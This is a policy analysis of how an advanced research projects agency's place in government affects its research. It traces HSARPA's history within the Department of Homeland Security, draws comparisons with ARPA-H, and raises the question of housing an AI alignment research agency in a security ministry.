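# Where an ARPA sits in government: HSARPA, ARPA-H and the case of an alignment agency in a security ministry

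## What an ARPA is and what its place in government decides

An ARPA, or advanced research projects agency, is a small government body that pays outside researchers to attempt projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. The name comes from the agency that the US Department of Defense set up in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite. That agency is now called DARPA, with a D for Defense, and is still by far the largest ARPA. According to DARPA, the president's budget requests $5.039 billion for it for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The United States has since copied the design for energy (ARPA-E), intelligence (IARPA), homeland security (HSARPA) and health (ARPA-H).

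Each of these agencies sits inside a larger organisation, its parent, which has its own daily work. Some parents leave their ARPA more or less alone, while others choose its projects, hire its people and write its budget.

### Programme managers and milestones

In the ARPA model of research funding, programme managers on limited terms choose, steer and stop projects with little committee review. The managers are scientists or engineers who join from universities, companies or other parts of government to pursue a problem they care about. DARPA's *Program Managers*, a page on the agency's website, gives their typical stay as less than five years. ARPA-H's *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026), the health agency's budget request to Congress, gives three to six. Both agencies say the limit creates urgency, and ARPA-H adds that turnover brings in new ideas. But a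 manager who leaves after four years may leave a ten-year problem half finished, and whether anyone takes it up again depends on the agency and whoever oversees it.

A programme starts with a problem. The manager writes down what the programme would achieve and defends it by answering a list of questions from George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, gives some of them: how do people do this today, where do present methods fall short, what is new in the approach, and why might it succeed now? The manager then invites proposals, picks the teams and stays involved while they work.

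Picking teams is a large part of a programme manager's job. *People, Places & Things* (Price, Ho and colleagues, 2026) maps 23 ARPA-E programmes as networks of people, institutions, papers and patents, and describes their managers as assembling capabilities as well as funding projects. Where two programmes overlapped, they shared institutions more than individual researchers. This is consistent with managers building a new team for each problem, but the maps start from the agency's own impact sheets and cannot show that the teams caused the results.

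Milestones give the manager leverage over the work. DARPA tells bidders for one type of agreement that each milestone needs a description, criteria for completion, a due date and a payment schedule. Suppose a team promises a sensor that detects a certain chemical. Under its agreement, the team might receive one payment when the sensor works on a laboratory bench in month nine, and the next when it works outdoors in month eighteen. If the bench test fails, the manager can end the project and spend the rest of the money on a rival approach. Price and colleagues treat mid-project increases and cuts as normal in this kind of funding.

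Most public funding for science works differently. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of medical research, investigators usually propose their own projects and committees of fellow scientists judge them, a process called peer review. NIH then largely leaves the investigators it funds alone. Sekar and Gallo (2021), in *Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H)*, an earlier paper for the same congressional service, cite data suggesting that such a process may underfund risky work. A proposal that two reviewers love and three think absurd will tend to lose to one that all five find solid. Sekar and Gallo also point out that NIH already ran programmes for risky research before anyone proposed an ARPA for health, and that governments can also support such research through prizes or awards to promising people.

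Researchers who study the ARPA model recommend it only for some kinds of work. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that it works best between basic and applied research, on potentially important technologies that others have left unexplored.

Peer review makes it harder for a department to bend a grant programme to its own needs, because the department has to influence one or more committees. In an ARPA, one manager and one director decide what to fund. The agency's placement matters because anyone with power over those two people has power over the research.

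### Hiring and contracting

The ARPA model usually comes with two legal privileges. One lets the agency hire outside the ordinary civil service rules, so that it can recruit a specialist quickly, for a fixed term, at a salary closer to what industry pays. Having this privilege does not guarantee that it will be used. In 2016 Congress widened the power of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent of NIH, to hire scientific experts in this way, but Sekar and Gallo report that the department had not used the new authority as of May 2020.

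The other privilege is the power to make "other transactions". DARPA's *What are OTs?* defines an other transaction as an agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, and most of the rules written for those three forms therefore do not apply to it. The government uses a procurement contract to buy something for its own use. It uses a grant to support work for a public purpose without taking a substantial part in the work, and a cooperative agreement when it does take a substantial part. Congress gave DARPA the power to make other transactions in 1989. Other agencies need their own permission from Congress.

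Other transaction agreements are meant to attract companies that would otherwise refuse government work. According to DARPA's training slides, *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026), they are not subject to the federal procurement regulation, the cost accounting standards, the formal process by which losing bidders protest, or the statute that normally settles who owns patents from publicly funded research. The parties negotiate these matters instead. Criminal law on false claims, civil rights law and export controls still apply.

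The same slides list three drawbacks. These agreements often take longer to negotiate than ordinary research contracts, demand more of the programme manager, and may lose safeguards along with the rigidity. The standard clause that lets the government end a contract at its own convenience also does not apply automatically, so an agency that wants to be able to stop a project has to include that right in the agreement. This takes skilled contracting officers, and it matters whether they work for the ARPA or for its parent.

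### Independence and autonomy

The Congressional Research Service, citing Azoulay and colleagues, names two key components of the ARPA model: independence for the agency, so that it can form its own mission and culture, and autonomy for programme managers to select and fund projects.

Independence and autonomy are separate requirements, and an agency can have either without the other. Suppose an ARPA answers only to the head of government, but its director sends every project to a panel of eminent professors for approval. The agency is independent, but its managers have almost no autonomy. Now suppose an ARPA's managers may fund anyone they like, provided the work meets a need on a list that the parent department draws up each year. Those managers have a good deal of autonomy in choosing teams and methods, but the agency has no mission of its own and cannot work on a problem that the department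 has not yet noticed.

The original ARPA shows how the two can support each other. Its Information Processing Techniques Office funded the computer network from which the internet grew. According to *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*, a programme manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the director of the office and the director of ARPA. This gave managers great autonomy, but it depended on conditions higher up. The office took only 5 to 10 per cent of ARPA's budget in the 1960s, and the congressional committees hardly noticed it. Jack Ruina, who directed ARPA until 1963, was busier with missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. The directors protected the office's budget by stressing the military's need for better computing. The managers' freedom therefore came partly from deliberate protection and partly from a lack of attention, which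 a new agency cannot count on if the press has covered its founding.

### Five controls

From here on, "placement" means which parent an ARPA has, its level within that parent, and which of its decisions the parent controls. Those decisions fall under five headings.

The first is the research agenda. A parent that sets it can fill the ARPA's programme with its own offices' immediate problems. It can also control the agenda without giving orders. ARPA-H tells Congress that it does not allocate money to research areas in advance and that its managers identify the problems. It also says that those managers design programmes in line with the administration's priorities, under five focus areas that match the department's goals. Both statements may be true, but it is hard to judge from outside how much freedom they leave a manager.

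An ARPA's place in government also includes its reporting line, meaning the official its director answers to. That official can approve a programme, delay it or overrule the director, and a director some levels down can reach the head of the department only through people with other priorities. The reporting line can differ from the agency's legal home. Congress made ARPA-H part of NIH, but its director answers to the Secretary of HHS. HSARPA's director answers to an under secretary.

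A parent that controls an ARPA's budget can ask for less money or steer it towards more urgent work. In the United States, Congress funds agencies through two kinds of law. An authorisation creates an agency and its powers, often with a figure for how much Congress may give it. An appropriation provides the money for a given year, and an authorisation alone provides none. The amounts can differ widely. For fiscal 2026, ARPA-H had an authorisation of $500 million and an appropriation of $1.5 billion. The appropriation can also come first. Congress gave ARPA-H its first $1 billion in March 2022 but did not pass the law formally establishing it until the end of that year.

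An ARPA's parent has the most influence over its budget through the request the administration sends Congress before Congress appropriates. Congress may disregard that request. For fiscal 2026, the administration asked for $945 million for ARPA-H and Congress provided $1.5 billion. How long the money lasts also matters, because a manager whose money expires in September has a reason to keep a failing project going until then. In its original proposal for ARPA-H, the Biden administration asked for funds that would remain available for three years, partly so that managers could move money out of projects that missed their milestones.

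A parent body that supplies an ARPA's staff and services can slow it down without touching its budget, by taking eight months to clear a recruit or sign an agreement. It can also help a great deal. According to the Congressional Research Service, Renee Wegrzyn, ARPA-H's first director, said in December 2022 that NIH's computing support and security checks had freed the new agency's team to concentrate on hiring managers and starting programmes. Building all of that alone would seriously distract an agency with the equivalent of 132 full-time staff and $1.5 billion to spend, more than $11 million per person.

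The last control is over publication. A parent that holds it can classify results or require researchers and officials to get clearance before they speak. Security parents do not always use this power fully. IARPA, part of the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, leaves most of its research unclassified and open to publication. The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title directs the homeland security department to keep its research unclassified as far as practicable, though it leaves the department to decide what is practicable.

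### Two agencies and a proposal

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created both the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and HSARPA, the Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency. Congress put HSARPA under the department's research arm and gave it two competing jobs: to promote revolutionary changes in technology, and to speed up the deployment of equipment against threats the country already faced.

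ARPA-H, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, was created two decades later. By then Congress had several earlier ARPAs to learn from, and its members argued openly about whether an agency for risky research could thrive inside NIH, which some of them thought too cautious. Congress put ARPA-H inside NIH and gave it legal protections that HSARPA never had.

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims their designers intend, and to check that they do. Checking is a large part of the work, because a system may behave well in a test for reasons that will not hold once people rely on it. An alignment ARPA would fund this research using the ARPA model. A government might put it in a security ministry, a department whose main work is defence, policing, intelligence or homeland security.

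Whether that would be a mistake depends on what decides the survival of long-range research, the kind of parent or the ARPA's level and powers within it. The two American cases can help answer this. The members of Congress who wanted ARPA-H outside NIH worried that a cautious institution would make a cautious agency, whatever the statute provided. If they were right, no drafting will make a security ministry a safe home for alignment research. Before ARPA-H existed, however, Sekar and Gallo suggested that its success could depend more on its leadership and on the design of its law and programmes than on where it sat in government. If so, the choice of ministry matters less than who holds each of the five controls.

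## HSARPA's legal powers and its place in the homeland security department

Congress created HSARPA in section 307 of the Homeland Security Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security appoints the agency's director, who reports to the Under Secretary for Science and Technology. The Under Secretary runs the Science and Technology Directorate, the department's research arm. Section 307 sets no term of office for the director and gives the director no way to bypass the Under Secretary if the two disagree.

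The director's main duty is to run the Acceleration Fund for Research and Development of Homeland Security Technologies. The U.S. Code requires the director to use the Fund for competitive, merit-reviewed grants, cooperative agreements or contracts with outside bodies such as companies and universities. Congress authorised $500 million for the Fund in fiscal 2003 and whatever sums were necessary in later years.

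### What the Fund was for

The Fund's first purpose is to support basic and applied research to promote "revolutionary changes" in technologies for homeland security. The second is to advance the development, testing, evaluation and deployment of critical technologies. The third is to speed up the prototyping and deployment of technologies that would address vulnerabilities. Congress added a fourth in 2015, covering technology for investigating child exploitation.

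Only HSARPA's revolutionary research resembles DARPA's mission. DARPA also builds prototypes, but the military services deploy them. The Homeland Security Act put HSARPA's research and deployment into one fund and set no minimum for either. Morgan (2003) noted in *Research and Development in the Department of Homeland Security*, a briefing for Congress, that the Act gave little guidance on the balance. HSARPA could legally have spent nine-tenths of its money on either equipment for the following year or ideas that might take fifteen years.

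Jane Alexander, HSARPA's first deputy director, used the example of monitoring city air for dangerous germs to illustrate the range. In *Homeland Security Research Develops*, an interview published by the military communications association AFCEA, she explained that several cities already had air collectors, but staff had to pick up the filters every day and drive them to a laboratory. A collector that analysed its own samples and transmitted the results would be a medium-term improvement. Monitoring a much larger area would need a new kind of system and more time. HSARPA could lawfully fund any of this work.

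Congress reserved one share of the Fund for the work of an operating component, the Coast Guard. (Operating components are the parts of the department that do its daily work.) Until fiscal 2005, at least 10 per cent of the authorised money was for better surveillance of ports, waterways and coasts, so that the Coast Guard would not have to pull ships and aircraft off other duties. The Under Secretary controlled this share by agreement with the head of the Coast Guard, and the law gave HSARPA's director no say over it.

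### The director's powers and the Under Secretary's

The clause most favourable to an independent agency lets the director invite proposals on specific vulnerabilities the director has identified. A determined director could have built a research programme on it, but the clause only permits these invitations and provides no money outside the Under Secretary's control.

Section 307 also provides special hiring powers, borrowed from a defence law, with first appointments of up to five years. This is close to the usual ARPA arrangement, except that the powers belong to the Secretary. Congress also let the Secretary use flexible agreements called other transactions for a five-year trial, and HSARPA could use them only through the department.

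The Under Secretary's powers are much broader than HSARPA's. The Congressional Research Service's *The DHS Directorate of Science and Technology* (2009) reproduces the full list, which includes setting priorities for research against terrorist attacks, directing and funding that research, and overseeing the department's guidelines for merit review. Under another section of the Act, the Under Secretary runs outside research programmes through grants, cooperative agreements and contracts, which HSARPA's director also uses. HSARPA therefore had no exclusive claim on any kind of research, including revolutionary research.

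The law required that HSARPA exist and that its director report to the Under Secretary and administer the Fund. It allowed the director to choose problems and support risky work, but let the Under Secretary decide how much of the directorate's money and work would go through HSARPA, and how much of that would be risky. Shea (2013) notes in *The DHS S&T Directorate* that the Act did not define the directorate's structure either, so each Under Secretary could rearrange the offices around HSARPA.

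### Setting up the agency

The first Under Secretary, Charles McQueary, had run a technology company within the defence contractor General Dynamics and took office in April 2003. The administration had planned to name HSARPA's director as soon as possible after 24 January 2003, but Morgan found in June that it had not yet announced anyone. Alexander, who had spent three years as DARPA's deputy director, was recruiting programme managers that summer and expected to start with 20 to 35. By January 2004 the agency had its first director, David Bolka, a retired naval officer who had worked at Bell Laboratories and Lucent.

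The directorate began spending before HSARPA had the staff to do it. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Survey of the Science and Technology Directorate* (2004) reports that HSARPA passed $33 million in fiscal 2003 and $30 million in 2004 to an interagency group on counterterrorism technology, which invited proposals and managed the resulting contracts. The whole directorate, which one executive called a "startup within a merger", had the equivalent of 79 full-time staff in fiscal 2003 and an approved 140 in 2004. It relied on other parts of an equally new department for recruitment, computing and purchasing.

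HSARPA adopted many of DARPA's working methods. For an early project on detecting chemical and biological attacks, it asked companies for short summaries of their ideas, so that they could get feedback before paying to prepare a full proposal. It received more than 500. By August 2004 HSARPA had made 17 awards under the project, with an estimated first-phase budget of $6.6 million. Part of the work was on a mobile laboratory that could identify chemical agents in the field. Contractors received payments when they met agreed milestones, as in a DARPA programme.

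These details come from *Homeland Security* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review also shows that HSARPA had the legal power to use flexible agreements but depended on other offices to write and sign them. An Army office in Maryland awarded the agreements for the detection project. The homeland security department's own procurement office had the equivalent of one full-time employee supporting the directorate's purchases at the start of fiscal 2004 and six by the end. Officials told GAO that some candidates for contracting jobs had gone elsewhere because the department took so long to process their security clearances.

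### A fund with no line in the budget

For fiscal 2004 the administration requested $350 million for the Acceleration Fund, almost half of the $803 million it requested for the directorate. On paper this was a substantial ARPA, though much smaller than DARPA, which had about $2.8 billion that year. I infer the DARPA figure from Issues in Science and Technology's *From the Hill* (2004), which reports a requested increase of 9.1 per cent, to $3.1 billion, for the following year.

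But the $350 million was part of the directorate's budget, which was divided into portfolios that each covered a threat or a type of work, such as biological attack or technical standards. Morgan explained that HSARPA was "not a separate program" and would manage research within these portfolios. Even the Coast Guard's share, about $35 million, came under a portfolio for the department's conventional missions.

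The Inspector General's budget table for fiscal 2003 and 2004 follows the same pattern. It lists $198.5 million for biological countermeasures in 2004, $127 million for nuclear and radiological ones and $70 million for universities and fellowships, but has no line for HSARPA or the Fund. In these years the Fund seems to have been little more than a name for the part of other budgets that HSARPA would handle. This weakened the director considerably. If a sensor project failed with $5 million left, for example, the director could not move the money to an unrelated idea without outside approval, because it belonged to the sensor's portfolio and HSARPA did not run the portfolios.

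### Who chose the projects

The portfolios belonged to a separate office for plans, programmes and budgets, whose head also reported to the Under Secretary. Its 16 portfolio managers collected requests from the department's components and from state and local users. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, the managers entered these requests in a grid, with customers such as the Coast Guard and the Secret Service on one axis and types of threat on the other. Technologies that several customers wanted got higher priority. The grid is a sensible way to find common needs, but it leaves out problems that no customer has noticed yet.

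The portfolio managers then recommended technologies to the directorate's leaders. Once a technology was approved, the portfolio managers worked with programme managers from the other offices to decide which office should develop it. Technologies that needed extensive research went to the Office of Research and Development, which used national and university laboratories. Those that needed little research and could quickly reach a proof of concept went to HSARPA, and those ready for a pilot or field test went to Systems Engineering and Development.

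This was an odd division of labour for an agency modelled on DARPA, since it sent many of the least mature technologies elsewhere. HSARPA did do some research that nobody had requested. An executive gave the Inspector General's staff a hypothetical example in which officials would hand small sensors to millions of commuters in the morning and collect them in the evening, to learn whether anyone had passed through a cloud of germs. Nobody in the department had asked for such a device or knew how to build one. HSARPA would try to do so, but research of this type made up less than 10 per cent of the directorate's mission.

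It is unclear how closely the staff followed the official process. The Inspector General's account relies heavily on interviews with the directorate's own leaders, and Nextgov's *GAO to DHS* (2005), a news report on a later GAO review, says auditors found no process for deciding who would carry out research projects. Seven of the 16 portfolio managers were on temporary loan from other institutions, and five came from national laboratories, which received about $175 million, or 23 per cent, of the directorate's research budget in fiscal 2004. GAO thought some of the managers on loan might unknowingly have broken conflict-of-interest law, and recommended that the directorate settle its process and define their role in it. HSARPA was therefore competing for projects without settled rules, and some of the people who could influence the decisions had come from its competitors.

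The arrangement also split responsibility for each project. An HSARPA programme manager answered to HSARPA's director but got money from a portfolio manager, who had only indirect authority over the work. The two lines of command met only in the Under Secretary's office. The Congressional Research Service saw some advantages in this, since portfolio managers could move money between government laboratories and private companies, and HSARPA could spot connections between portfolios. But it also found that the structure complicated oversight and confused outsiders, including many in Congress.

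Alexander's better argument for tying HSARPA to the portfolios was about transition, the handover of a result to the people who will use it. DARPA may prove that a concept works and then wait years for a military service to adopt it, by which time the technology may be obsolete. At HSARPA, a portfolio manager would follow a risky project from the beginning and, once it worked, could drop something else from the portfolio to make room for it.

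This was a serious answer to a familiar weakness of ARPAs, but it restricted what HSARPA could work on. Alexander said that the agency would pursue only requirements that users had already established, and he warned companies against sending unsolicited proposals, although a route for revolutionary ideas might come later. He also acknowledged that it would be hard to keep a revolutionary culture while serving customers' current needs.

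### Mostly conventional research

In a January 2004 interview with Government Executive, *Homeland Security research agency has lofty vision*, HSARPA's director, Bolka, called the agency's name "a little bit of an unfortunate title" because it made everyone think of DARPA. Only about 10 per cent of HSARPA's work was comparable to DARPA's. The directorate as a whole was putting about 90 per cent of its resources into immediate problems. Bolka expected the balance to shift in four or five years, probably under another director.

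Bolka's estimate fits the Inspector General's figure of less than 10 per cent for research that no requirement had prompted, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both numbers came from the directorate's own officials within a few months of each other. *Important Hearings on Homeland Security S&T Program* (2004), a bulletin from the physics organisation AIP, puts basic research at 15 per cent of the directorate's budget in fiscal 2004 and says the administration wanted to cut that to 8.4 per cent the next year. These figures are consistent with a small share of DARPA-like work but do not measure it, because basic research can serve a stated requirement and a risky project can be entirely applied.

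HSARPA had good reasons to start with immediate problems. The homeland security department opened less than eighteen months after the attacks of September 2001, and both Congress and the White House wanted projects under way quickly. One official saw "a lot of low-hanging fruit", meaning technology that companies or laboratories had already developed and the department could adapt. HSARPA also had a job that DARPA has never had, which was to manage conventional projects as well as risky ones. DARPA can specialise because the Defense Department has many other organisations for ordinary research and development. Alexander described HSARPA as the homeland security department's external funding arm, so if it had taken only risky projects, another office would have had to manage the conventional ones.

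More money did not obviously change the directorate's mix of work. *Homeland Security Research and Development Funding, Organization, and Oversight* (Knezo, 2005) reported that the directorate's research budget was to reach almost $1.4 billion in fiscal 2006, nearly 20 per cent more than the year before. The directorate's own presentation of that request, *FY 2006 Budget Brief* (Albright, 2005), still gave it the task of supplying both "revolutionary and existing technologies", with requirements worked out alongside the people who would use them. In 2006 Senate appropriators called the directorate "a rudderless ship", but they were criticising its management as a whole, which does not show that they wanted riskier research.

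The Congressional Research Service in 2009 and Shea in 2013 both concluded that the directorate at first used HSARPA for essentially all of its outside research, most of it conventional work with only moderate risk. In at least one large exception, the directorate gave its programme to protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles, with an estimated budget of $96 million, to Systems Engineering and Development, even though private companies did the work. McQueary could assign projects this way because the law did not reserve any for HSARPA. His successor, Jay Cohen, later used the same discretion to take the conventional research away from HSARPA, leaving it a small agency for risky projects.

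## How the department's operating agencies came to set HSARPA's projects

Jay Cohen, a retired rear admiral who had led naval research for six years, took over as Under Secretary in August 2006. By then the directorate's critics included its intended users. Officials in the department's components and local police, fire and ambulance crews complained that it pursued research for its own sake. Within months, Cohen reorganized it on the model of the Office of Naval Research. He sorted its projects into a transition portfolio, which was to deliver technology to users within three years, a basic research portfolio, which could take five to eight years, and an innovation portfolio, run by HSARPA, for risky projects with large potential benefits.

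The National Academy of Public Administration's *Department of Homeland Security Science and Technology Directorate* (2009) reports that the directorate judged none of HSARPA's existing work revolutionary and moved all of it, except two small-business programmes, to the other portfolios. Congress had requested the review, which drew on more than 200 interviews. The directorate's judgement was harsher than Bolka's 2004 estimate that about 10 per cent of the agency's work resembled DARPA's, but its new leaders had their own projects in mind and so had a reason to be strict.

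### A small agency behind a fence

Cohen gave the emptied agency two programmes. O'Neil, a department official, describes them in *The U.S. Department of Homeland Security Science and Technology Directorate*, an account of the reorganisation. Homeland Innovative Prototypical Solutions (HIPS) was to demonstrate prototypes of "game-changing" technologies in two to five years, at moderate to high risk. High Impact Technology Solutions (HITS) was to establish in one to three years whether an idea could work. A successful HITS project would yield a proof of concept, which someone would still have to turn into a prototype and then a product.

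HSARPA received $38 million in fiscal 2007, while DARPA received $3.115 billion, about 80 times as much. Shea thinks HSARPA did some DARPA-style research but was too small to take on problems of the scope that DARPA addressed. In 2008 it had 18 active projects, with roughly $2 million a year for each if its budget was still about the same.

Officials told the National Academy of Public Administration that they had to fence off this money because Congress and the components were "risk averse". The directorate set the amount partly by judging how much the components would let it spend on research that did not meet their near-term needs. By 2009 the innovation portfolio had about 4 per cent of the directorate's funds. The components therefore influenced the size of HSARPA's budget even while they had no vote on its projects.

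The fence gave HSARPA's own staff little autonomy. Cohen personally chose the first projects and the organisations to carry them out, which the department's inspector general thought could look like a conflict of interest. The inspector general wanted HSARPA's director to make these choices, but the Under Secretary kept the final decision. Programme managers answered both to HSARPA's director and to the head of a technical division elsewhere in the directorate.

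The agency did behave like an ARPA in one respect, its willingness to end projects. It stopped 5 of its 18 in 2008, and one official said no other office in the directorate actively stopped projects that were not producing results. In its first two years only one project, a forensic camera, reached a user, when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took it for further development. But two years is too short to judge a programme that allowed up to five years for a prototype.

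### The components get a vote

Cohen's larger change was to let the components decide how to spend the transition portfolio, which was outside HSARPA and had about $361 million in fiscal 2009, almost half of the directorate's budget. Under McQueary, the directorate had made these choices itself. The components now made them through twelve integrated product teams, each with its own budget and a subject such as cargo security or cyber security. Officials from one or two components led each team and had the final say. Other interested components could vote, but the directorate's staff could not.

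A team began by asking its members for "capability gaps", meaning things they needed to do but could not, such as detecting tunnels under the border. The directorate's staff then checked whether a suitable product already existed or someone else was developing one. The team ranked the gaps that remained. The directorate then drew up a research plan with costs, and the team chose projects from it. A group chaired by the department's deputy secretary reviewed the results. Because of the federal budget cycle, a project started about two years after it was chosen.

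When the teams began work, the directorate and the components also reviewed 167 existing programmes. They ended about 15 projects, mainly because no component wanted the results. In the foreword to the Department of Homeland Security's *High-Priority Technology Needs* (2008), Cohen wrote that the directorate's investments were "tied directly to technology gaps identified by my customers".

The National Academy of Public Administration interviewed component officials, and almost all of them thought the teams were a great improvement. Its panel agreed that the teams made adoption more likely, but it also found drawbacks in letting users lead. Component officials might not know what new science had made possible, or might overlook a need that several components shared. In some teams, members bargained until everyone got something. There was also no procedure for comparing one team's priorities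 with another's, so a project near the top of one team's list could get money while a more important project in another team went without.

The components were also reluctant to commit in writing. The directorate asked them to sign an agreement for each project that stated what they needed and how they would adopt the result. The agreements were not binding, yet components had signed them for only 49 of the 114 transition projects in fiscal 2009. Members of a team had little reason to sign, because the team would spend its budget either way.

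### O'Toole puts the research back

Tara O'Toole, a physician and expert on biological weapons, became Under Secretary in November 2009. At a hearing in March 2010, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate* (2011), subcommittee chairwoman Yvette Clarke told her that most of the directorate's technologies never reached the department's purchasing programmes. O'Toole replied that the directorate's first job was to develop technology for the operational needs of the components and first responders. She called Cohen's teams "key" and wanted to make them more consistent and rigorous.

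In August 2010 she moved the directorate's six technical divisions, which managed research in fields such as explosives and border security, into HSARPA. She had an ordinary managerial reason. The National Academy of Public Administration had criticised the number of officials reporting directly to the Under Secretary, and O'Toole's reorganisation cut it from 21 to 10, according to a later hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Science and Technology on a Budget* (2012).

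HSARPA became much larger as a result, but the work it gained was mostly conventional research with moderate risk. The Department of Homeland Security's web page *About the Science and Technology Directorate* described HSARPA's task as "identifying, developing, and transitioning technologies" to counter a list of threats. Cohen had separated the risky projects from the research that served the components' immediate needs. After 2010 both belonged to HSARPA, and the directorate judged them by the same process.

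### From a joint strategy to a cancelled project

The directorate and a component began by writing a joint research strategy. Their staff studied how the component did a job, such as screening air passengers, and where it fell short. They then agreed on areas for research and on how the results would reach the field, and officials from both organisations signed the strategy. The directorate issued a joint strategy for aviation security with TSA in 2011 and later signed others with the Secret Service and the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings.

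HSARPA then mapped its projects to the priorities in these strategies. This showed which projects served an agreed need and where a new one might fill a gap. The mapping also put ideas that no component had asked for at a disadvantage, because a programme manager proposing one could not point to a signed priority in its favour.

In *Testimony of the Honorable Tara O'Toole* (2013), O'Toole told senators that all of HSARPA's research projects were based on strategies developed with users. Two months later, Shea wrote that the directorate had signed strategies with only some of the components, often on a single subject, and that those for the Border Patrol and the department's health office were still drafts. Some strategies were with other departments, such as an agreement on chemical and biological threats with the Agriculture Department's animal health service. O'Toole acknowledged that the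 directorate's duties in biosecurity and civilian cybersecurity went beyond what its users in the department required.

Every project then went before a panel once a year. The project's manager submitted a written account and gave a talk, and the panel scored the project's likely impact and feasibility against criteria chosen by the directorate. The panel included the directorate's leaders, outside experts, senior component officials and representatives of first responders. A component could therefore help write the strategy that justified a project and then help score the project each year.

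O'Toole said that large companies had developed this kind of portfolio review and that some defence laboratories also used it. Scoring every project on the same scale let the directorate compare a vaccine with a baggage scanner, which Cohen's separate teams could not easily do. But the process also brought back review by committee and put people with urgent problems of their own on the panel.

Shea reports that a project's likelihood of success helped separate high scores from low ones, and warns that this could further reduce high-risk research. He also notes that annual scoring may favour quick results even when the strategies cover several years. He suggests that the directorate might limit that danger by watching its criteria closely and instructing the panel carefully.

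Biesecker reported in *DHS S&T To Put Resources Behind Fewer Projects* that, after an intensive review of about 200 projects, O'Toole said, "we're going to do far fewer projects". The directorate used the scores to combine projects with similar aims and end underperforming ones, and it used them again when its budget fell. Concentrating the money might give a promising project enough to succeed, as Shea observes, but it might also leave some threats without any research.

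Under the portfolio review, an idea could lose points for being unlikely to work before anyone had tested it, whereas a DARPA manager can back such an idea until it fails a test.

Senate appropriators called the review "effective", and for fiscal 2013 Congress directed the whole department to adopt it. The Coast Guard later reviewed its own research in a similar way.

### What happens to a long shot

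A preference for likely successes can reduce the total benefit of research. Suppose, for example, that HSARPA can afford only one of two projects that cost the same, and that users will adopt whatever works. Project A would improve an existing baggage scanner, while Project B would try an entirely new way of detecting explosives.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 5% |
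| Benefit if it succeeds | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Expected benefit | $40 million | $100 million |
| Expected benefit of ten such projects | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Chance that at least one of the ten succeeds | almost 100% | about 40% |

A project's expected benefit is its chance of success multiplied by the benefit if it succeeds. This is the average return an agency would get from funding the same kind of project many times. A panel that ranks projects by chance of success picks A, even though B's expected benefit is two and a half times as large.

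The table's last row shows why a sensible official might still choose A. Ten independent projects like B have about a 60 per cent chance of all failing (0.95^10). The agency would need 45 of them for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and more if several were likely to fail together because they relied on the same untested idea. With 18 such projects, the number HSARPA had in 2008, the chance of at least one success would have been about 60 per cent. A small agency can therefore choose good projects for several years and still have no successes to show Congress.

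Reviewing projects one at a time makes the problem worse. A panel that predicts failure for every project like B will be right 19 times out of 20, and nobody will see the benefit of the one it should have kept. The case for B depends on funding many such projects, and a manager defending only one will find that case hard to make.

The directorate's actual review scored impact as well as feasibility, so a panel that gave impact enough weight would have kept B. But O'Toole told the Senate, as evidence of progress, that the share of investment aimed at outcomes with both high impact and high feasibility had risen from 38 to 54 per cent in three years. Despite its very high impact, B would not have counted towards that share, because its feasibility is very low.

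### Apex projects

The components had their most direct influence through Apex projects, which the directorate introduced in 2011. The head of a component named an urgent operational problem, and if the Under Secretary agreed, both signed a charter setting out their responsibilities. O'Toole (2012), in *Testimony of the Honorable Tara O'Toole*, described the projects to House appropriators as high-priority and high-value, with a "short turn-around".

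Each side supplied a team with a similar mix of skills. The directorate had usually stopped at a working prototype and left the rest to the component. In an Apex project it stayed on to fit the technology into the component's daily operations, which could mean changing procedures as well as equipment. This made each project more expensive, and unless Congress added money, the directorate had to take the difference from other research. Shea said the urgent projects might displace work on long-term problems.

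The first Apex project was for the Secret Service, which wanted better equipment for protecting the president and other officials when they travel. According to O'Toole, the directorate delivered ten technologies in two years, and by July 2013 the Service was using several of them. These included a small portable surveillance camera system that cost a third as much as the one it replaced, and ballistic shields that agents could transport and set up more easily. These were useful improvements to equipment the Service already had, and the ideas for them did not require an ARPA.

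The second project, which Shea calls "Apex-like", was with Customs and Border Protection, the agency that polices the borders. The directorate and the agency agreed to end it. The directorate's list of lessons afterwards included getting a commitment from the highest leaders on both sides and writing down the project's goals and scope. Two projects, one completed and one abandoned, are too few to establish a success rate.

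Shea found that the directorate also relied on personal relationships between officials to look for willing partners for Apex projects. Shea thought that components with a good first experience might come to take most of the support. The method also left out any danger that a component head did not yet consider urgent.

### The case for letting users choose

The department had a strong argument for tying research to its users, because many of the directorate's earlier prototypes had worked but gone unused. O'Toole blamed projects that did not reflect leaders' priorities, a lack of plans for trying prototypes in the field, and the failure to arrange in time for a company to sell the product or a component to buy it. Some components told the National Academy of Public Administration that they had not received a single product in five years, and others could name only one or two.

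Users can also improve the research. They know what they can afford, who will maintain the equipment and what their staff will tolerate. The Coast Guard, for example, needed a way to track small boats approaching seaports, because many of the boats lack the identification devices that large ships carry. The directorate worked with maritime agencies to develop software that could find the boats in signals from existing coastal weather radars. People who know the operation well are more likely to find cheap solutions like this.

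Early involvement also helps a component budget, because it has to plan its purchases years ahead and a joint strategy shows when a new product may be ready. The component may even share the cost of the research. The share of the directorate's projects with outside funding rose from 12 to 55 per cent between 2010 and 2013. This is fairly good evidence that other organisations valued the work, although they may also have preferred projects that were already close to completion.

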